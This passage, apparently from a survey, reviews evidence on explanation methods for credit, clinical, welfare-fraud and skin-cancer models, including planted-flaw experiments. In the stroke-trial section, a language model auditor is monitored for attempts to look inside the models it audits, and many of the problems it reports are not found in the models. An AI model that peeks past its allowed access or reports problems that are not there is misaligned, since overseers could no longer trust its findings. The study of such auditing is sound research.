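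One benchmark changed four random features, and the other changed the four features most closely correlated with those the tool named. The second is harder to beat because the tool has to distinguish features that matter from features that are only correlated with them.

| Source of the four reasons (complex models) | Neighbours approved | Average change in predicted default risk | Applicants approved after the changes |
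|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP values | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 percentage point | 3% |
| Random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The signed SHAP tools beat both benchmarks on every complex model, while LIME beat each benchmark only a little more than half the time. Even with the best tool, improving the four factors it gave as reasons got only 15 per cent of applicants approved.

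Blattner and colleagues suggest several explanations for this low figure. Some applicants were far above the 10 per cent limit, and the changes had to stay within the range of the data. Four features also have little effect in a model that uses hundreds. A complex model may have separate features for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, so improving one leaves the others unchanged. Blattner and colleagues do not report the best result that any four features could achieve. There are about 7.5 billion ways to choose four features from 652, but a partial search could give a useful estimate. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the tools and how much from the models.

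The benchmarks may also have been too easy to beat. The companies stated which direction of change would help for the features they named, but the researchers used SHAP values to set the direction for the random and correlated features. The sign of a SHAP value can give the wrong direction even for a linear model, so some benchmark features may have been moved the wrong way. The neighbour test avoids this problem.

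These results are more encouraging than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that SHAP cannot reliably show whether raising a feature would raise the output. One likely reason is that the changes tested here were large. In the earlier example of three risk programs with the same attribution, a small cut in card use from 90 per cent had a different effect under each program. A cut of one standard deviation, to about 61 per cent, lowers the score under all three, from 40 to about 11, 22 and 16. SHAP compares an applicant with the average, so it is a better guide to the effect of a large move towards the average than of a small one.

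### Signed and absolute rankings

Two of the SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign. The model approved 15 per cent of the neighbours for one tool and 24 per cent for the other, several times the rate for signed rankings.

Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 15 per cent and an applicant's is 20. Her SHAP values, in percentage points, are:

| Feature | SHAP value |
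|---|---|
| On-time mortgage payments | −7 |
| Missed card payments | +6 |
| High card use | +5 |
| Low total debt | −4 |
| Recent credit inquiries | +3 |
| Short credit history | +2 |

A signed ranking lists the four positive features as reasons for the refusal. An absolute ranking lists the first four rows, including her mortgage payments and low debt, which counted in her favour. Other applicants with these strengths are more likely to be approved, so a tool that uses the absolute ranking does badly on the neighbour test. It also does badly on the perturbation test, because improving something that is already good often has little effect.

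Both tools can start from the same SHAP values, so the error comes from how someone turns those values into reasons. This also complicates the comparison with LIME, because two of the three LIME tools ranked by absolute size, which may explain some of LIME's poor performance.

### When the two tests disagree

For the logistic regression, signed SHAP did better on the neighbour test and LIME did better on the perturbation test. In the neighbour test, 9 per cent of neighbours were approved for signed SHAP, compared with 18 per cent for LIME and 27 per cent for random features. In the perturbation test, LIME's reasons brought 16 per cent of applicants to approval on average, compared with 9 per cent for signed SHAP.

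Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did well because its linear approximation suits this model. The test's design may also have helped, since moving a feature by a fixed amount favors tools that find features with large weights, whereas SHAP also accounts for how far the applicant is from the average.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that several common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They also examine a method from Wells Fargo researchers that uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference in score between a refused applicant and an approved one. In their example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent inquiries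 add 2.5. The formula splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a refusal letter with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

The two FinRegLab tests would rank that letter differently against one naming card use and missed payments. The alternative letter would do better on the perturbation test, because correcting its two factors would remove 7 points of risk, while correcting missed payments and inquiries removes 5.5. It would do worse on the neighbour test, because neighbours who match on card use and missed payments may have long credit histories and then share only 3 points of the applicant's risk. Neighbours who match on missed payments and inquiries share at least 5.5.

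Measuring the effect of each correction separately can also fail, because when two factors are each enough to trigger the same penalty, this test attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must depend on what the letter is for. If an applicant needs to spot errors in her file, the Shapley letter's omission of card use should matter a great deal, since correcting a wrong entry there would remove 4 points.

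### Agreement between tools

Two tools often gave the same applicant different reasons for the same model's decision. The table shows how many of the four reasons a pair of tools shared on average.

| Pair of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, related features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two tools | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Two signed SHAP tools | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
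| Two LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

The last column uses 14 groups based on the type of information, such as loan balances or severe delinquency. Lenders often combine features this way when they write to applicants. Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping removes much of the disagreement among the better tools. This seems too generous for the 14 groups, since the average number of reasons that two signed SHAP tools did not share fell only from 2.21 to 1.75. Agreement rose to an average of 3.10 shared reasons when features were grouped by type of loan, but with only four such groups, many of the matches could be due to chance.

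The correlations between differing reasons are better evidence that the tools were picking up similar information. The reasons that two signed SHAP tools gave in the same position on their lists had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs of features. For LIME, the average was 0.13.

Changing the model also changed the reasons. The two complex models were almost equally accurate, but when the same signed SHAP tool gave four reasons for each model's decision, only about 1.2 of them matched on average. This is not necessarily a fault, because the models may have learned to use different features. But the reasons should not be read as an account of what went wrong in the applicant's life, because that does not depend on which model the bank bought.

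### One-year paths to approval

The companies also had to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They knew which features could change in that time and how much people's records typically changed. Some companies searched among the features with the highest SHAP values, one compared each applicant with similar approved applicants, and others used automated searches for the smallest set of changes. The researchers then entered the suggested values into the models.

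| Model | Average changes per applicant | Applicants approved | Changes beyond any seen in the data over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

On the XGBoost model, the most successful tool got 98 per cent of applicants approved, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. The least successful suggested four changes and got 7 per cent approved. On the logistic regression model, one tool got every applicant approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any in the data.

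A company's reasons for a refusal often differed from the changes it suggested. For roughly a third of applicants, its four reasons and its path to approval had no features in common. Advice also varied greatly between companies. On the XGBoost model, two companies' paths had no features in common for 88 per cent of applicants.

Even the successful paths are only edited records that a model would approve. The companies had information about how each feature changes, but not about which features change together. Blattner and colleagues give the example of an applicant who pays down her credit cards with a personal loan, which could cancel much of the benefit. Other changes might bring further improvements that the tools did not count. The researchers say that predicting the effect of an applicant's behaviour probably requires knowing the causal relationships between features, which the data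 alone cannot supply. The study had no causal model, so the approval rates in the table do not show how many people would succeed by following the advice.

### Limits of the study

Because the study used real data and complex models, nobody knew which four features mattered most for each refusal. The study could therefore compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks, but could not measure how often any tool was right. Randomly chosen features are an easy benchmark to beat in a model with 652 features, because most of them probably have little effect on any one decision.

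The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features. This limited how much the companies could use their knowledge of lending and prevented anyone from testing the wording an applicant would receive. Converting features into that wording can introduce further errors. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) points out that reducing 1,500 features to a few reasons loses more information than reducing 15 does, and gives lenders more opportunity to omit reasons they would rather not disclose.

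The models were also less refined than those banks use, because the researchers built them with standard software and without the repeated testing and revision that a lender would normally carry out. A bank might remove many of the overlapping features, which could make four reasons more informative. Some companies supplied their own models, which had not gone through a lender's full review either. With these models, acting on the four reasons got between 11 and 38 per cent of applicants approved.

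### A vendor's test and the choice of comparison group

Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) criticises the FinRegLab study for using models that no lender had deployed and for not grouping features into reasons. Zest AI sells explanation tools and took part in the study, so it has an interest in how the tools are judged. Its own test replaces all the features behind one reason with values from approved borrowers and scores the applicant again. Zest AI counts the reason as valid if the score improves and the reason drops off the list of main reasons. In its example, removing an applicant's recent missed payments lowers her risk of default from 58 to 27 per cent.

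On one of Zest AI's lending models, the average improvement in score ranged from 15 per cent for overdue collection accounts to 53 per cent for credit limits. Testing grouped reasons is an advantage over the FinRegLab design. But Zest AI reports no comparison with random or correlated groups of features, and for many such groups, giving a refused applicant an approved borrower's values would probably improve her score. The second condition is also easy to meet, because a Shapley value measures the effect of differing from a reference population. If that population consists of approved borrowers, giving the applicant their values automatically removes most of the attribution.

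Zest AI also claims that no method in the FinRegLab study outperformed the best Shapley-based one on either simple or complex models. This is true of the complex models, but a LIME tool came first in the perturbation test on the logistic regression.

The choice of reference can change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose a lender's risk score adds one point for every 10 percentage points of card use and subtracts one point for every year of credit history. A refused applicant has card use of 70 per cent and a four-year history. Compared with someone at 40 per cent and six years who was only just approved, her card use accounts for 3 points and her credit history for 2. Compared with one of the lender's best customers, at 20 per cent and 15 years, her card use accounts for 5 points and her credit history for 11, so the main reason changes from card use to credit history.

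Official US guidance gives two examples of a comparison group: applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and all applicants. The Wells Fargo researchers' method allows several reference points, but their example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference point close to the approval threshold, because a refused applicant needs to know where she fell short of approval rather than how she differs from the bank's best customers.

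## Experiments with planted flaws

The tests on real credit data could not show how often an explanation tool was right, because nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known fault into a model, hiding it, and seeing whether an explanation or an auditor reveals it. For example, they could make a credit model understate the risk of every applicant over 60 with a mortgage, then ask an auditor what is wrong with the model.

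A model may not learn a faulty rule planted in its training data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls such rules decoys and notes that a good one has to be both learnable and natural. An explanation of a single output can reveal the decoy only if the decoy affected that output, so the choice of cases matters. A fair test also needs some models without decoys, because otherwise a method that reports a fault in every model would seem to work.

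### Image models that learned the wrong thing

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network could sort empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They applied 15 attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed to the output. They compared each heat map with one for the background alone, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, so the methods revealed this fault.

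Other faults were harder to see. When the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the training images, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as if the label had been right. In another test they reset a trained network's upper layers to random values. Several methods still produced almost the same heat maps, so those maps can't have depended on what the upper layers had learned.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each person saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With the three heat-map methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants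 firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might depend less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

However, expertise may not make heat maps more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

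### Faults that nobody suspects

An auditor usually does not know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one dataset, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To check each model, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as flawed if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class associated with the signal, and as clean if fewer than 10 per cent did.

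For tagged hand X-rays, the flawed models' heat maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag. The clean models' heat maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though those models ignored the tag. On the dog photographs the ranges were almost the same, 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed models and 0.73 to 0.81 for clean ones. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could not tell whether the model used it. Adding the tag to an untagged image and running the model again would have shown whether it did, and the researchers had used this test to sort the models into flawed and clean.

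A user who does not suspect the tag may never examine a tagged image, and a heat map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag. On untagged images, three of the four methods gave noticeably different heat maps for flawed and clean models, but a user normally has only one model and so cannot make that comparison.

In a second study, 200 people rated dog-breed models, and the researchers warned some of the participants about possible misleading signals. The table gives their median ratings. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on an output.

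| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When people had no warning, explanations lowered their rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. Influence functions lowered the rating of the clean model just as much. Only people who received both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the flawed model.

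Researchers still use the design, with finer control over the planted flaw. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a coloured patch, a background or a tint matches the correct answer in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training images, which varies how reliably the cue predicts the answer. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports better detection than the 2022 study. The researchers planted five misleading sounds, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The detection method identified three of the four precisely, described the fourth only vaguely (as a continuous sound instead of wind), and raised no false alarms.

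### A language model as auditor

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in models that, like a lender's, work on a table of features rather than images or sounds. They used the public records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models used 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness, to predict either death within six months or the broader outcome of death or dependency. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model for each outcome, then made three flawed copies of each of the eight clean models.

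They added the flaws to the model's log-odds. Raising the log-odds by 1 changes a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, and lowering them by 1 changes it to 27 per cent. Subgroup flaws lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, and steps shifted them by 1 above a cut-off. A reversal turned a risk factor's effect into its opposite.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Found by the language model | Found by the script |
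|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death | 21 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Implausible step | Risk jumps for patients who joined more than 24 hours after their stroke | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions. Its only tool ran code and returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients the auditor invented. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 uses of the tool, each of which could cover many invented patients. The auditor had instructions describing the three kinds of problem, but it wasn't told that anyone had planted a flaw. Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed and fixed a problem with the tool's error messages, which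 could expose the planted code. They also reviewed every use of the tool afterwards and found no attempt to look inside the models in these audits.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so there are effectively only 24 cases. The language model found the flaw in 23 of them, with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent. The flaw it missed reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This was the smallest effect reversed, at 0.29 in log-odds, while the others were at least 0.44. Smaller flaws may be much harder to find, but one miss is too little evidence to say how much harder.

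A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24. They knew which kinds to look for and gave the script the list of ten established risk factors from which they had drawn the reversals. Even so, an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial run on simulated outcomes, and they had to change its search method. The language model had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge, although it was also told the kinds of problem in advance. Neither result shows how well an auditor would detect a kind of flaw it had not been told to look for.

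Each audit also produced a formula that imitated the model. On average, these formulas reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9 per cent for a formula fitted by an analyst. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, so they are easier to test than to read. Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with access to the networks' internal weights, but this barely improved the formulas.

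### False alarms

The 96 audits reported 1,132 problems, with more on clean models (17.3 on average) than on flawed ones (10.0). The number varied greatly with the kind of model. Logistic regressions averaged 1.5 problems, while the two kinds that build their predictions out of many small steps averaged about 20, and an audit that looks for steps will find them in any such model.

Liu and Yang had decided in advance that a reported subgroup or step would pass their check if it appeared in the model's average behaviour with a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds. A report that the model had reversed the effect of a risk factor passed if the factor's average effect was negative. They expected at most a tenth of the 1,089 reports they could check to fail, but 60 per cent did. They then sorted the failures by what the model actually did.

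| Result | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Present only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures were therefore not inventions. But the below-threshold group has no lower limit, and its median step was 0.15, enough to raise a risk of 50 per cent to 54 per cent. Liu and Yang also chose these categories after seeing the results.

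Claims that a model had a risk factor backwards passed least often. Only 22 of the 113 that could be checked passed, and at least 21 of those 22 described planted reversals. In 62 cases Liu and Yang did not find the claimed problem in the model, although some of these claims may be true of a particular patient that the language model invented. A hospital that acted on such a claim without checking it could change a sound model to fix a problem it didn't have.

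The order of the list helped when the model had a large planted flaw, which came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but it was a poor guide otherwise. The language model listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those 21, Liu and Yang did not find the first listed problem in the model. They recommend having a program check every reported problem on the model before a person reads the list. This requires more queries but no data on what later happened to the patients.

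### Accurate descriptions and facts about patients

The language model also listed relationships in the clean models that it labelled unexpected, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than their separate effects would suggest. There were 601, not counting established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested them on the 7,578 patients who had joined the trial after the training period and whose outcome was known. A relationship held if, after adjustment for the 25 inputs, it had the stated direction and a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. They ran the same test on random pairs of inputs and on relationships from a regression scan, a simple statistical search of the training data.

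| Source | Held in later patients | Held, of those that first passed the same test on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The first comparison favours the scan, whose shorter list contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the scan and the language model did about equally well. Many of the language model's relationships were repeats from different models. Without the repeats, 19 held, and the scan had also found 16 of them. All 17 established relationships held, so the test could detect real ones. The language model's low rate is mostly due to flexible models picking up noise from their training data, which an accurate description of the model includes.

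A relationship that holds in later patients is only an association. The trial randomly assigned aspirin and heparin, but the 25 inputs describe patients before that assignment, so none of the inputs was randomly assigned. For example, patients who had a brain scan before joining the trial might have died less often because hospitals scanned the most stable patients first. A model could use this pattern, an auditor could describe it correctly, and it could hold for years, even though scanning more patients might not prevent any deaths.

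A model can use an input that has no association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that models use some features only to cancel noise in others. Suppose a model predicts stroke risk from blood pressure, but the monitor reads too high in hot rooms. If the model also has the room temperature, it can correct the error by giving temperature a negative weight. A faithful explanation will then show that heat lowers the predicted risk, although room temperature is unrelated to strokes.

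### Why the theorems allow this success

The pessimistic theorems about verification concern an auditor who receives random cases and has to check explanations supplied by someone else. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the auditor chose its own queries and had no supplied explanations to check. Choosing queries matters most for rare cases. Only about 1 per cent of the trial's patients were unconscious, but all three audits of the model in which the effect of unconsciousness was reversed found the flaw, because the auditor could create as many unconscious patients as it needed. To look for a step in the effect of blood pressure, it could copy a patient and change one number, whereas an auditor with only real records would need two patients who matched on the other 24 inputs. It also received exact log-odds, which carry more information than the yes-or-no decisions that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg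 consider.

The models were also small. With 25 inputs, there are 2,300 possible sets of three, which a program can search quickly. FinRegLab's complex credit models have 652 features, which make about 46 million sets of three. A flaw that depends on three features would be much harder to find in those models, even for someone who could choose the queries freely.

Günther and colleagues prove theorems about how much an explanation reveals when a program could be arbitrarily complicated, and they conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the program is already simple. The stroke models were fairly simple, since even the analyst's 42-term formula reproduced most of their behaviour. The planted flaws were also simple, and the auditor could easily have missed a flaw confined to one narrow combination of 20 inputs. Nobody tried to deceive the auditor, for example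 by answering its queries from a different model.

### Readers who take explanations for causes

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people mistake a fact about a model for a fact about the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also received counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The nine factors included a higher degree, a smart watch, expensive haircuts and a penthouse flat.

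Everyone then rated how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The explanations led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone, but did not significantly change expectations. Readers seem to have treated the factors as better ways to raise a salary, but not as better predictors of one. The effect was small, and the recommendations for a degree and for a change of sector, which people already rated highly, did not change significantly.

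Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found the effect again. This time they showed some participants a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations rather than the causes of higher pay. The note reduced recommendations to about the level in the groups that saw only a prediction. This is encouraging for anyone who writes explanations, but the participants were advising an imaginary friend and had just read the warning. Someone who has been refused a loan and faces a real decision might respond differently.

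Researchers make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists claims from published papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution. Another is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors assess each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year. All the counsellors saw a model's risk assessment, and 79 of them also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values. Decisions were worse when the display included a feature whose apparent effect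 contradicted the counsellor's belief. Wan and colleagues suggest that the conflict made counsellors give that feature too much causal weight and neglect others, but they did not measure the counsellors' causal beliefs. They also assigned the explanations by job centre, with only three centres in each group, so differences between the centres could account for some of the result.

Testing whether readers can predict a model's decisions may not reveal that they misunderstand how it makes them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations of known accuracy to predict the decisions of a simulated AI system. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked which one the system had used.

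## Audits of systems in use

Liu and Yang planted flaws in their stroke models, so they knew what an auditor should find. Nobody has a list of the flaws in a program that a city or company built for its own use. An outside auditor can still answer the model question by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes, provided that she has the real program and her changes make sense. In practice, auditors often have to work with less than the real program or need a second model to make the changes.

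### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model to help choose which of them to investigate for fraud. The model used 500 decision trees to turn 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, sometimes with home visits. People could lose part or all of their benefits over small errors.

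Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and *WIRED* magazine spent nearly two years obtaining the model through freedom-of-information requests. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that they received the source code, internal evaluations and eventually the trained model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left the records of about 12,700 people in a file of charts. The records had no names and did not show who had broken the rules.

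The journalists tested every input in two ways, only the second of which is an intervention. The first was to compare the scores of real people, such as the men and the women in the data. The second was to make two copies of all the records, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and score both.

Some inputs have to change together. For example, a person listed as a parent must have at least one child, so the journalists changed both fields at once. They found more than 130 such rules in the code and data. Following these rules removed the plainly impossible profiles, but some unlikely ones remained, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

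The two methods gave different answers. In the table, "flagged" means having a score in the range of the top tenth.

| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing the input for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (with one child) |
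| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Poor Dutch on all the proficiency inputs | – | About 2.2 times as likely |

Parents scored high mostly because of other information in their files, such as a past relationship, and only slightly because of the parenthood fields. The gender field alone added almost 0.02 to women's scores, but other inputs that favoured women offset about half of this increase. An auditor who only compared real people's scores would have overestimated how much the model used parenthood and underestimated how much it used gender.

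The measured effect of language proficiency depends on how many fields an auditor changes. About 20 inputs concerned language. If an auditor edits only the exam result, the other inputs still describe a fluent speaker, so the effect looks smaller than when all the proficiency inputs change together.

Age affected scores the most. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest people scoring highest. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880, so the data provided little evidence for this pattern.

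The model's treatment of caseworkers' comments was discovered from its documentation, not by changing its inputs. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a *WIRED* article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city coded any comment as 1 and a blank field as 0. Praising someone's motivation therefore affected the score in the same way as criticising it. A letter giving "your caseworker's comments" as a reason for an investigation could have been accurate, but nearly every reader would have misunderstood it.

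### From scores to places on the list

The *WIRED* article also converts scores into ranks on the city's list. A typical 30-year-old man ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, and anyone ranked above about 27,000 risks an investigation. The journalists edited his record step by step until it matched that of "Sara", an invented single mother.

| Change to the record | Places moved towards investigation | New place |
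|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The total is more informative than the individual steps because, as with Shapley values, each step's share depends on the order. Gender might have moved her further or less far if it had come last. The first jump also looks surprisingly large next to an average gender effect of less than 0.02. This may be because a decision tree can make gender matter much more for one profile than for another, and because scores probably bunch together in the middle of the list, where a small change in score moves a person past many others. The places are approximate because the journalists did not have the real list. They drew 30,000 random scores with the average and spread that the city had given them.

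### What Rotterdam's audit left open, and what the city did

The tests show what the model responded to, but not whether people with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations. Even those outcomes would not explain why poor Dutch might predict recorded violations. One possible reason is that people misunderstand the forms, since the data put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in one category. Another is how the city chose people to investigate. The training data included cases that began with anonymous tips and with checks on particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode area. If tips uncover more violations than random checks do, and neighbours report women more often than men, a model will learn to associate women with fraud even if both sexes break the rules equally often.

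Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021, before handing over the model, so the audit did not cause the suspension. Accounts of the reason differ, though both may be true. Braun and colleagues report that the city said it suspended the system because its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. A companion article from the Pulitzer Center attributes the pause to criticism by government-backed auditors, who found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them.

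The city accepted the journalists' overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. It promised a more transparent replacement but declined to share details, so outsiders could not check whether the replacement used the same inputs. The model's code had contained a test for over-represented groups. The city confirmed that it had never used this test but said it had run similar checks.

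### Skin-cancer classifiers and redrawn photographs

Testing whether a classifier uses uneven pigment in a photograph of a mole requires redrawing the photograph, because an auditor can't edit pigment as a single field, the way they can edit gender in a welfare file. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained neural networks to do this redrawing in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from May 2023.

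Researchers audited five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Only two were consumer products, the publicly available phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and the researchers extracted the models from the apps' installation files. The third was a 2018 version of ModelDerm, an academic classifier. A later version is approved for use in Europe, but its developers declined to share it. The other two programs were reproductions of well-known research models.

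For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators that could alter a photograph so that the classifier produced a chosen score. They made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. For 192 photographs per classifier, two dermatologists then listed the differences between the versions, without knowing which version was which or which classifier was being tested.

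In most pairs the malignant version had a darker lesion, which doctors also treat as a warning sign. The exception was ModelDerm on magnified images, a type absent from its training data. The classifiers also responded to features outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots on the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole picture. Some of these effects differed in direction between classifiers. DeepDerm, one of the reproduced research models, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant. A tint can come from the lighting or the camera, so changing either could change the result for the same mole.

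### The image generator is an approximate causal model

Each altered photograph is a claim about how the picture would have looked if the classifier had scored it differently and it had remained a realistic picture of the same lesion. The generator determines which attributes change together and which stay fixed. It therefore functions as a causal model of skin photographs, although it has no arrows or equations that a person could read, and it can be wrong in ways similar to an explicit causal model.

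An image generator used to explain a classifier can mislead by changing something that the classifier ignores. Suppose doctors tend to photograph worrying lesions next to a ruler, and a classifier ignores rulers. DeGrave and colleagues started from a method that trained its generator to imitate real images with the desired score. Such a generator could learn to add rulers to its malignant versions, and the dermatologists would then report that the classifier relied on rulers. DeGrave and colleagues changed the training so that an altered image only had to resemble real photographs in general, which no longer rewards adding a ruler. They also required the generator to be able to turn the altered image approximately back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

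A generator may also be unable to make a change that would affect the classifier's decision. In his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, which includes a revised account of the audit, DeGrave (2024) notes that such generators struggle with large changes of shape. The altered photographs might therefore never reveal that a classifier relied on the size of a lesion.

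To check the generators, the researchers compared two altered images with each other instead of comparing one with the original, so that a flaw present in both would cancel out. They also discarded any pair that did not receive opposite classifications and any image in which either dermatologist saw drawing errors. When they retrained the generators from scratch, the same attributes changed.

In the most convincing check, the researchers used a mathematical formula instead of a generator to shift the colour of 20,260 photographs, then ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved the scores in the directions that the dermatologists' notes had suggested, with the largest average change a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm. This confirms the finding about tint, which a formula can change without altering anything else. No comparable formula adds hair or rearranges pigment, so the evidence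 for those attributes still depends on the generators.

A similar check of brightness was less successful. Some malignant versions had darker skin around the lesion, especially for the reproduction of a competition-winning model. The preprint presented this as insight into why such classifiers do worse on dark skin, but acknowledged that the generators could not separate skin tone from lighting. The dissertation leaves the explanation open because further experiments that changed the brightness directly led to different conclusions depending on the method. This change from the preprint matters because a direct dependence on skin tone and a dependence on poor lighting require different repairs.

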